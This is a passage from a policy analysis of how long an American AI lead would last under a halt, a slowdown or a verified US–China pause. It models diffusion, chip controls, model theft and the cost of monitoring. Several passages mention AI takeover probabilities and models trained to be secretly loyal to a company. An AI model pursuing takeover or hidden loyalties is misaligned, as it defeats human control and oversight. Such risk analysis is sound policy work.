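China's total speed at that moment is *a* + *d* × *G*, which is the same as *a* × (1 + *u*). As China closes the gap, its speed falls at a continuous rate of *d* per month. When the gap reaches zero, China has nothing left to copy and its speed is just *a*. The catch-up time is therefore the time its speed takes to fall from *a* × (1 + *u*) to *a*:

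catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The raw lead is the gap divided by China's speed before the halt, *G* / (*a* + *d* × *G*), which simplifies to *u* / (*d* × (1 + *u*)). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives the result that Gan calls Proposition 1:

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

The ratio is close to 1 if diffusion is tiny and grows without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

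A *u* of 3.9 means that China gets 3.9 times as much progress from diffusion as from its own research, or about 80 percent of its total progress. If the raw lead is six months, the formula for the raw lead gives 6 = 3.9 / (*d* × 4.9), so *d* is about 0.13 and diffusion closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. The catch-up time is the natural logarithm of 4.9, which is 1.59, divided by *d*. This comes to 12 months, twice the raw lead.

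The table follows this example through the year. One unit is the progress that either country made in a month before the halt.

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | China's monthly progress from its own research | China's monthly progress from diffusion | China's total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
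| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

China closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

With no diffusion, a China that had kept pace entirely through its own research would continue at full speed after an American halt and catch up in six months, the same as the raw lead. That figure assumes a stronger China, so it doesn't show that diffusion protects the leader. If the United States could somehow cut off all diffusion to the weaker China in the table, China would advance at only 0.20 a month and need more than two years to catch up.

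### What has to be true for the estimate to hold

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to find how much diffusion would produce it, rather than calculating it from data. Gan's model therefore shows how the estimate could be right but does not confirm it.

The estimate assumes that most of China's progress comes from diffusion. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the raw lead is six months, the share must be about 80 percent. It rises to 94 percent for a raw lead of four months and falls to 58 percent for a lead of eight. Nobody has measured the real share. The evidence from Kimi K3 suggests that Moonshot used American models but also did substantial work of its own.

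Gan also has a fuller model, in which China's own research speeds up during the halt because it gets more compute and better AI assistance. The model starts at a future point, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. With the raw lead held at six months, less reliance on diffusion gives these catch-up times:

| Share of China's initial progress from diffusion | China's own research speed, compared with the leader's at the same capability | Catch-up time |
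|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months |

Comparing the number of chips in each country is a rough way to check which row is realistic. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Under that assumption, China would need only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute to reach its research speed in the first row.

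China has considerably more than that. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, or one-fifth as many. Under the square-root rule, one-fifth of the compute gives 45 percent of the speed. The closest row is the third, where catching up takes 7.6 months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its controls. Even then, China would have about 30 percent of the American speed and would catch up in around nine months.

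This check is crude because the chip estimate is old, each country divides its chips among many companies, Chinese researchers may get less out of each chip, and the square root is an assumption. But a full year would be right only if China's own research were much weaker than its compute would lead us to expect, so the real figure may well be lower.

The raw lead is also uncertain. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of China's progress, China would take twice the raw lead to catch up, so a raw lead of four to eight months would last eight to 16 months. A government that did not know the true figure could safely count on only eight months.

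### What security and chip controls would add

The United States could make its lead last longer by reducing diffusion or by slowing China's own research. Better security and measures against distillation would do the former, while chip controls mainly do the latter. In Gan's fuller model, the results are:

| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| China's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
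| China's own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months |

The table seems to favour security, but it compares a 50 percent cut in diffusion with a 25 percent cut in research speed. With equal cuts, the simple formula gives almost equal results: about 13.7 months for a 25 percent cut in either, and a little over 16 for a 50 percent cut. (The fuller model gives less time because China's own research keeps accelerating.)

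Gan's Proposition 5 gives the general rule for small cuts. Slowing China's own research by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the raw lead to the catch-up time. Reducing diffusion by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. In the main example, the raw lead and this difference are both six months, so a 10 percent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. If the raw lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, slowing China's research would add twice as much time as reducing diffusion. If the raw lead were four months, reducing diffusion would add twice as much. Security is therefore the better choice if China mostly copies, and chip controls are better if it mostly does its own research.

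Neither would be easy to achieve. Under the square-root rule, slowing China's research by 25 percent means taking away about 44 percent of its research compute. New export controls mostly slow the growth of research capacity, because they don't remove chips that Chinese companies have already installed, and halving that growth adds only 1.3 months. To make much difference during a one-year halt, the controls would have to be in force well before it began.

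The current controls could be tightened considerably. Anthropic says US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. McGuire says the White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned chips in Thailand. US law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

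McGuire doubts that the United States can fully stop distillation. But distillation replaces only part of the training process, so he recommends making the rest harder by cutting off access to American computing power. Anthropic says distillation also requires a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls might reduce diffusion too.

Anthropic thinks acting against both chip smuggling and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It has a commercial interest in both measures, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors. The estimate also assumes that American companies continue at full speed. But if the United States halted with such a lead, China would need at least a year to catch up, even if diffusion did not slow down.

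A halt could also make distillation easier. If companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, access to their models would probably become cheaper and more plentiful, including for anyone who wanted to copy the models.

### Does diffusion fade?

The extra six months in the main example come entirely from assuming that diffusion slows as the gap closes. There is good reason to expect this, because as a Chinese model approaches Claude's level, Claude outperforms it on fewer questions, and Claude's answers become less useful as training data.

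Other kinds of diffusion might not slow in the same way. *Why America Wins* points out that companies learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it, reading papers about it and hiring the rival's researchers. They could still do all of this after a halt. If American companies have many methods that Chinese ones have not yet copied, progress may depend on how fast Chinese engineers can absorb them. Diffusion would then continue at full speed until Chinese companies had copied them all. In the extreme case, China would catch up in six months, no later than if it had never relied on diffusion.

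Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories also use American models to speed up their own AI research. During a halt, this help would continue even as the gap closed, because a programmer in Beijing with access to Claude could keep using it until a Chinese model was as good, and then switch.

Diffusion may well slow less than Gan assumes, in which case catching up would take between six and 12 months. It would help to know how quickly Chinese models improve after a stronger American model goes on sale, and whether that improvement tails off.

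### Could China steal the frontier?

Gan's model treats diffusion as gradual, but a theft could close the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against state attacks. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise warned that frontier laboratories lacked adequate protection against a state that made them a priority target. It mentioned a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design.

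The effect of theft would depend on what was stolen. If documents or code let China close half the gap on the first day of the halt, the catch-up time in the simple model would fall only from 12 months to about eight, because the second half of the gap takes longer to close than the first. If China stole the weights of the best American model, it would catch up immediately. It would then be about two and a half months ahead after a year if its own research continued at 0.20 a month.

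China could not learn how to train the next model from stolen weights, and it would need a lot of chips to run the stolen model. *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals both American methods and finished models but still trails by three to six months through 2028. In that scenario, American companies protect their lead by continuing to train new models on their larger supply of chips, which they could not do during a halt.

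The strongest model might not be publicly available. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of unreleased models is the main danger to American interests. Chinese companies cannot distil a model that has no outside users, but a spy could still copy it.

On the other hand, a halt would give companies time to improve their security before they build more dangerous models that could be stolen. The AI Futures Project warns that if American companies race to superhuman AI with their present security, China could have it almost immediately afterwards. It thinks pausing while urgently improving security could give the United States a larger lead when superhuman AI arrives. This argument is strong if security improves before a theft happens, so it would make sense to protect the existing model weights before announcing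 a halt.

### Would the United States restart in time?

To keep its lead, the United States would have to notice that China was catching up, decide to restart and get training under way before the gap closed. In the main example, it could not wait until the last moment, because after nine months the remaining gap is worth only 0.7 months of progress at the old speed. That is far too small for today's tests to measure reliably, since estimates of the current lead differ by several months.

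Some observers thought Kimi K3 had erased the American lead, but McGuire interprets the hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI as showing a lag of about six months. A government that reacted to the model's launch might have ended a pause much too early. The gap could become even harder to measure, since Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary.

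The United States could regain much of its lead by restarting early. In the example, if it returned to its old speed after six months, it would advance more than twice as fast as China. The gap would gradually widen to its original size, because China had depended on copying to keep up. The United States would have gained six months for safety work with little lasting loss of position.

In Gan's fuller model, the United States could halt for three years, lose its lead after one, and still be the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting. By the restart, China would have had nobody to copy for two years, while American compute would have doubled every six months to reach 64 times its original level.

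This result assumes that China's own research is very slow, which the chip estimates make doubtful. It also assumes that American companies would keep buying chips at the same rate while barred from training new models. They might cut their orders instead, and would then catch up much more slowly.

A temporary Chinese lead could also do damage that would remain even if the United States later built a better model. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

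## If the United States slows down without halting

If American companies slow down instead of stopping, China has to catch up with models that are still improving. In its August 2026 proposals, the AI Futures Project treats a complete pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce one of several slowdowns. Companies would still train stronger models, but with less compute, with older AI assistants, or under a limit on how much danger they may create.

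### Ways to slow American companies

The most concrete of these rules would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that, before the rule, uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. That company would have to cut its capability research by more than 90 percent.

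Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work contributes to both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of almost everything they do with the share of compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone, while every competitor shared the benefit. Chinese and open-weight developers could also read the results, so any capability advances in them would help those developers too. The AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover would be worth as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. It would set the safety share at about 5 percent at first and raise it once the system worked.

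A company might also disguise research as work for customers. It could sell computing time to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data and then buy the data. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and auditors with the same access as trusted employees would check compliance.

The main alternative is to require that models used for AI research be at least nine months old, which has little effect while progress is slow. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, a nine-month-old model could be a far weaker research assistant than the newest one. Fixed compute shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project prefers the delay to come late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help more with safety research, but Gan finds that late delays can raise worldwide risk if China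 keeps racing. The age rule would also be harder to enforce than compute shares, because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

The AI Futures Project considers a ceiling on risk the ideal option, if a government can run it competently. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes a catastrophe in a given period, and no company could exceed a limit such as 1 percent a month. In the worked example behind that number, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to get from fully automated coding to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover along the way. The ceiling lowers the chance of a takeover to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A company could comply without slowing down much, for instance by choosing a safer but less efficient design.

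A 40 percent chance of losing control is still enormous, as the proposal acknowledges. The proposal sets the ceiling that high because it assumes the United States acts alone and wants to stay ahead. The government could lower the ceiling if China adopted similar rules, or raise it if China sped up. Because the ceiling relies on the assessors' judgement, a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares leave less room for that because they apply to every company equally.

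Larsen and Dean's version, published in November, again limits compute. Companies would log what they use their chips for and publish the totals, and independent auditors would verify them. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

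### When China would overtake a slower leader

Gan's model gives the speed below which the United States would lose its lead. China's monthly progress is again *a* + *d* × *G*, its own research plus diffusion across the gap *G*. If the United States advances at speed *v*, the monthly change in the gap is:

*v* − *a* − *d* × *G*

The gap stops changing when this equals zero, which happens at:

*G* = (*v* − *a*) / *d*

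If *v* is greater than *a*, the gap settles at a positive size and China never catches up. If *v* equals *a*, the gap shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If *v* is smaller than *a*, China eventually takes the lead, unless the United States reaches the end of the race first. To stay ahead, the United States only has to outpace China's own research, because China would have nothing left to copy once it drew level.

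Suppose China's own research produces one unit of progress a month (*a* = 1) and diffusion closes 13 percent of the gap (*d* = 0.13). Both countries advance by 4.9 units a month, and China is 30 units, or about six months, behind. This is the main example from the discussion of a halt, measured in smaller units. The United States now slows to 2 units a month:

| Months after the slowdown begins | Gap | China's monthly progress | Catch-up time if the United States then halted |
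|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 4.9 | 12.2 months |
| 6 | 17.9 | 3.3 | 9.3 months |
| 12 | 12.4 | 2.6 | 7.4 months |
| 24 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 5.8 months |
| Eventually | 7.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 months |

China never passes the United States, and its own progress falls from 4.9 units a month to 2 because a slower leader gives it less to copy.

However, the United States gives up much of its safety margin. At the start it could halt for 12 months before China caught up, but after two years of slowdown it could halt for less than six. That would be a serious loss if an accident made a complete halt necessary. It also matters to people who, like Carl Shulman, want to save a pause for when AI speeds up its own development. Returning to full speed would rebuild the gap only gradually, taking a year to widen it from 7.7 units back to 25.

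Slowing down too much is almost as bad as stopping. If the United States advanced by only 0.5 units a month, half the speed of China's own research, China would take the lead after about 17 months, less than five months later than under a full halt.

Gan's fuller model expresses the threshold as a share of compute. In it, the United States normally spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, but 0.86 percent is enough to stay ahead. The minimum is so low because, in the main example, China's research runs at only 13 percent of the American speed. By the square-root rule, the United States can match that speed with 1.7 percent of its normal research compute. If the United States spends only 0.5 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety, China overtakes it after about 20 months.

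If the United States stayed close to the minimum, it would need about 47 months to make the progress it could make in 18 months at full speed.

### How much faster nine times the compute makes research

The minimum is probably higher than 0.86 percent, because the number of chips in China suggests that its own research is faster than 13 percent of the American speed. If 0.86 percent were enough, even the 5 percent left over by the compute-share rule would be ample. A better test of whether the United States can slow down without falling behind starts from the compute each country has.

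Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in October 2026 that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down, because its lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in models. Parrack puts the compute advantage at about nine to one. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent of total compute capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay from the Hoover Institution, puts the ratio at about seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten.

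The advantage in research is smaller because each country divides its compute among several companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers, but running them in parallel speeds up the work less than proportionally. Gan's square-root rule would give almost exactly the same figure.

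The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with less than a third of the compute it would need for full speed, and use the rest for safety, security or customers. It could also use twice as much compute for research as its Chinese counterpart and keep extending its lead.

But Parrack's figure also implies that Chinese research runs at about 53 percent of the American speed, four times as fast as in Gan's main example. This raises the minimum share considerably:

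| Estimate used | China's own research speed, compared with the American speed at the same capability | Minimum share of American compute for capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Gan, with China getting 81% of its progress from diffusion | 13% | 0.9% |
| Gan, with China getting 41% of its progress from diffusion | 42% | 9% |
| Parrack, comparing single laboratories | 53% | 14% |

On the second and third estimates, 5 percent would not keep the United States ahead indefinitely. If the spillover from safety research is equivalent to another 5 percent, the AI Futures Project's rule just meets the second estimate's minimum but falls short of the third's. Larsen and Dean's cap of 15 percent barely meets the third. The United States would not lose its lead as soon as it fell below the minimum, because China would first have to close the existing gap. It could therefore safely go below the minimum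 during a temporary slowdown, but not for years.

### What compute is worth outside research

A slowdown frees compute for other uses. Parrack argues that if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. That would be enough for several AI defenders against every AI attacker.

The ratio could be even higher. Suppose China has one unit of compute and spends half of it on research. The United States has nine units and spends half a unit to match that research. It then has 8.5 units left for AI workers, 17 times as much as China's remaining half unit. If three American laboratories each had to match China's research, the United States would still have 15 times as much left as China.

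RAND argues that China can find enough compute to train models comparable to American frontier models, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute for that training. But it says China lacks the compute to use AI throughout its economy, try more research approaches and sell AI services abroad.

Astral Codex Ten is less confident that more compute will win the competition over applications. It considers this the area where China is most likely to dominate, because China already leads in most kinds of advanced manufacturing. China could put slightly weaker models to work in robots, drones and factories while better American models answer questions in data centres. Requiring companies to use 70 percent of their compute for customers would not solve this problem, because customers could use that compute for anything.

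The nine-to-one comparison also assumes that the models are equally good. If a slowdown let China pull ahead, the United States might not make up the difference by running more copies of weaker models. In the British and American hacking tests, Kimi K3 was far behind the best models at exploiting Chrome's flaws, and running nine copies of it might not have closed the gap.

### If China pools its compute

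One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains why this could matter. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, with the American chips also more powerful. But it argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China only needs to concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American models.

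At the time, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. CSIS thought China could already build clusters that large, and could probably keep up as American ones grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips and perhaps to a million. Since 2022 China has also been developing a national network that shares computing power much like an electricity grid.

Pooling China's compute would sharply reduce the American advantage in research speed. If Parrack's Chinese laboratory started with a third of its country's AI compute and the government gave it the rest, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only about 1.1 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory's.

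The United States could pool its compute as well. Under the square-root rule, a single American project with nine times the compute of a single Chinese one would do research three times as fast. But pooling would mean merging the research of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete with one another and already worry that antitrust law prevents much more limited cooperation. China would have to overcome rivalries among its companies too, though its government has more power to force them together.

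Pooling chips would also leave China with fewer for serving customers, and it may not work for long. CSIS expects the strategy to fail once training a single frontier model takes millions of chips, which could happen by 2030. A training run with three million chips would have used nearly two-thirds of China's projected total for 2025. A slowdown could keep pooling viable for longer, because American companies with less compute for research would take longer to reach training runs of that size.

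### If export controls fail

The American compute advantage depends partly on export controls, and Parrack also objects that these might fail during a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government allowed direct sales of advanced chips.

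These figures cover only one year's additions, so the ratio of total compute would change more slowly. But if it fell to two, the United States would need to use 25 percent of its compute for research to match a China that used half of its own. Neither version of the compute-share rule would allow that much.

Smuggling has already been extensive. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, and that the US government has since tightened its policies. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up with the frontier because the United States leaves such loopholes open.

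The United States could slow its companies and enforce export controls at the same time, and some tools would help with both. Astral Codex Ten points out that safety advocates want location trackers in chips so that governments can monitor a future pause, and that the same trackers would make smuggling much easier to stop.

A long slowdown would make it harder for the United States to keep its compute advantage. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project forecast that the crucial period for an intelligence explosion would be 2027 and 2028, when SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would still be trying to catch up. A slowdown moves that period later and gives SMIC more time. According to Astral Codex Ten, China will probably solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. A one-year delay would therefore do little harm to the US lead, but a delay of five or ten years could eliminate the compute advantage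 that let the United States slow down without losing that lead.

### If the United States loses its lead by accident

Parrack also considers the possibility that the United States slows down too much and China pulls ahead. The AI Futures Project's answer, as with a halt, is for the United States to speed up again. Compute shares suit this because a government can change them a little at a time. Under the proposal, the government would measure the capability of American models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares accordingly.

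The government would also need to know how capable China's AI was, and American auditors could not inspect Chinese companies. CSIS expects China to hide major breakthroughs until it has fully developed them, and warns that the United States might learn of them only one or two years later. After two years at the reduced speed in the worked example, the United States would have less than six months to spare, so learning of a breakthrough a year late would be too late to prevent a Chinese lead.

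Like a halt, a slowdown would give American companies time to protect their models against theft. Parrack adds that a slowdown might reduce progress less than expected if a steadier pace prevented setbacks like OpenAI's.

If China got ahead, the United States might still recover quickly. Suppose China leads by the amount of progress it makes in three months. An American laboratory that returned to full speed and did research 1.9 times as fast as China would catch up in a little over three months, even if it copied nothing. If China had pooled its compute and reduced the American speed advantage to 1.1 times, catching up would take about two and a half years. Both estimates are optimistic because they leave out the help China's researchers would get from the better model.

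## Plan A: a verified pause by the United States and China

If China stopped too, the United States could pause without losing ground every month. The most detailed design for a joint pause is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is meant to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The AI Futures Project says that in the scenario it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's team wrote the scenario as a recommendation and gives something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to his 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

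### What the two countries would agree to

In Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and all developers briefly stop training new models while the governments work out the details. Training then resumes more slowly, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. By 2035 the best models match top human experts. The two countries hold the ceiling there until 2040, while those models work on making stronger AI safe. This second pause could continue if the safety problem were still unsolved in 2040.

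Each country would declare its AI chips and let the other inspect the data centres that house them. New chips would go only to licensed data centres, and since very few factories can make advanced chips, both governments could monitor the supply. Most existing chips are in enormous buildings that are hard to hide, and sales records would help to trace the rest. Plan A estimates that 98.5 percent of existing chips would be found. Each government, rather than a world regulator, would enforce the rules on its own companies and negotiate with other governments over what to ban.

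Companies would also have to publish their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, roughly describes a rule that lets everyone see whatever a company's own researchers can see and run whatever experiments those researchers can run. This covers training code and the designs of new models. Customers' conversations and model weights would stay private. The scenario, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, protects the weights because a hidden project could use them and because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

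Finally, each country could disable the compute that the other had built since the deal. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission messages from the rival country to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other could switch off or destroy its new compute and would expect the same in return. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction, and it is meant to leave both countries roughly where they were before the deal if the deal fails.

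### Who would catch up

One of Kokotajlo's principles for the plan is to "let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier". A company that trails OpenAI because it does not know how OpenAI trains its models could simply read how. It would still need chips, but the plan spreads those more widely too. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives these shares of the world's AI compute:

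| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040, under the deal | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The United States goes from having ten times as much compute as China to having less than twice as much. Under Gan's square-root rule, American research would go from about 3.2 times as fast as Chinese research to 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the world gains even more than China, with its share nearly quadrupling. The American lead shrinks even though every group's total compute grows enormously.

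Today's leading companies would lose the most. The METR researcher writes that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would give up much of its lead. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their customers and their experience running large systems, but any competitor with enough chips could offer a similar model. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity, with many equivalent products whose ingredients are public. The authors expect the leading companies to oppose the plan strongly.

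Open-weight developers such as Moonshot AI could use every method that Anthropic and OpenAI published, but could no longer publish the weights of their best models. In a reply under the critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the authors wrote that Plan A would still work acceptably without this ban.

This levelling is meant to prevent a future in which a few executives, or one president, control large numbers of AI systems more capable than any human staff. Publication would also let outsiders check whether a company had trained its models to be secretly loyal to it, and let safety researchers study the actual training process. The METR researcher describes outside review as slow now. Companies' lawyers vet the answers to prepared questions, and for months only a small group at METR could see everything the companies had shared.

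Publication also makes it less profitable to invent new methods, because competitors get them for free. The authors welcome this because they would rather have AI improve through more chips than through better algorithms, since a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Critics answered that being first is still valuable, and that researchers like to publish. According to a comment under the announcement, Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress will have to come from regulation.

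### Why the same gap gives less protection over time

Even if both countries comply, the American position weakens as chips accumulate. In Gan's main example, China would need 12 months to reach the frozen American frontier if it broke the agreement on the first day, 8.6 months if it did so after one year, and 5.7 months after two years.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the speed of China's own research doubles every year. In the simple model of a one-country halt, China makes 0.2 units of progress a month through its own research and 0.8 through diffusion. After two years of joint pause, its own research would produce 0.8 units a month, but diffusion would be no faster, because it depends on the size of the gap. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of 5.1 months, a little less than in Gan's fuller model.

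An inspection system that was fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. Suppose inspectors take ten months to notice a secret Chinese programme. If the programme starts on the first day of the pause, the United States finds out two months before China catches up. If it starts a year later, China has already been ahead for more than a month by the time inspectors notice.

### What it costs to deter cheating

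Faster inspections could make up for the lost time, but governments would have to keep paying more for them. Gan uses a simple game to find the point at which they would stop. Each country either complies or secretly advances, and a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. The outcomes have these values, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
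|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival does not find out in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan chose the numbers behind these values for illustration. A country's survival is worth 1, and full control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally if they both comply or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both comply, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing AI lowers it by 0.8. If both comply, each country's payoff is therefore 90 percent of 3 (1 for survival plus 2 for half of the control), minus 0.2, or 2.5. Gan says there is no evidence for how much governments value survival or control.

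A country that cheats on the pause gains 0.7 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts development, because racing is better for it than waiting. The resulting race leaves the cheat 1.5 worse off than if it had complied. With these values, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent.

"In time" means before the secret programme reaches the frozen frontier. As that period shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32 percent, and Gan assumes that the cost rises in proportion to their speed:

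| Months into the pause | Time China needs to catch up | Slowest average detection time that still deters cheating | Monitoring cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when China's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After that, both governments would rather race than keep paying, even if neither has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed.

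Deterrence in this game is also fairly weak. A government that cheated despite the odds would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent on the first day would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

The 18.9 months rests on assumed values, so it is not an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. Gan also tried the catastrophe risks from the physical part of the model, which are 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a three-year pause that holds. Restarting would then be so dangerous at first that threatening to do it would not be credible. The agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, there is less to gain from cooperating and the agreement fails almost immediately.

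### Cheaper monitoring and more equal rivals

The limit moves a long way when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
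| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| China gets 61% of its initial progress from diffusion, down from 81% | 8.0 |
| China gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
| China has as much compute as the United States but is six months behind | Never works |

Cheap monitoring helps a great deal, which is a good reason to develop inspection technology before anyone needs it. Plan A estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If so, the main drawback of monitoring may be having to let a rival inspect sensitive sites, which Gan's model leaves out.

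The last three rows are a problem for Plan A, because its open research and spread of chips would make the two countries more alike. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it catches up, so it leaves less time to respond. With equal compute and a six-month gap, China would start the pause only 4.4 months from catching up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

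If the two countries are equal in capability as well, either can take the lead as soon as it starts cheating. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement never works in Gan's game. If it takes 12 months, the agreement works until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Inspectors would have a much easier job if a brief lead brought little power.

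Plan A has two advantages over Gan's main example. Published research and mutual inspection would make it easier to verify that both countries were doing the safety work, which lengthens the agreement in the table. Compute would also grow more slowly. Davidson cites Plan A's figure of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. At the middle of that range, compute doubles every 18 months instead of every six, and takes nearly five years, almost the length of the planned pause, to grow as much as it does in Gan's first 18.9 months.

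Gan's pause also starts earlier, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A's five-year pause starts when AI reaches the level of top experts. The game therefore can't show whether Plan A would last until 2040. It does suggest that how equal the two countries become is a more serious concern than Plan A assumes, and that slow chip growth in the late 2030s is one of the plan's most important terms.

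### Compute overhang and the restart

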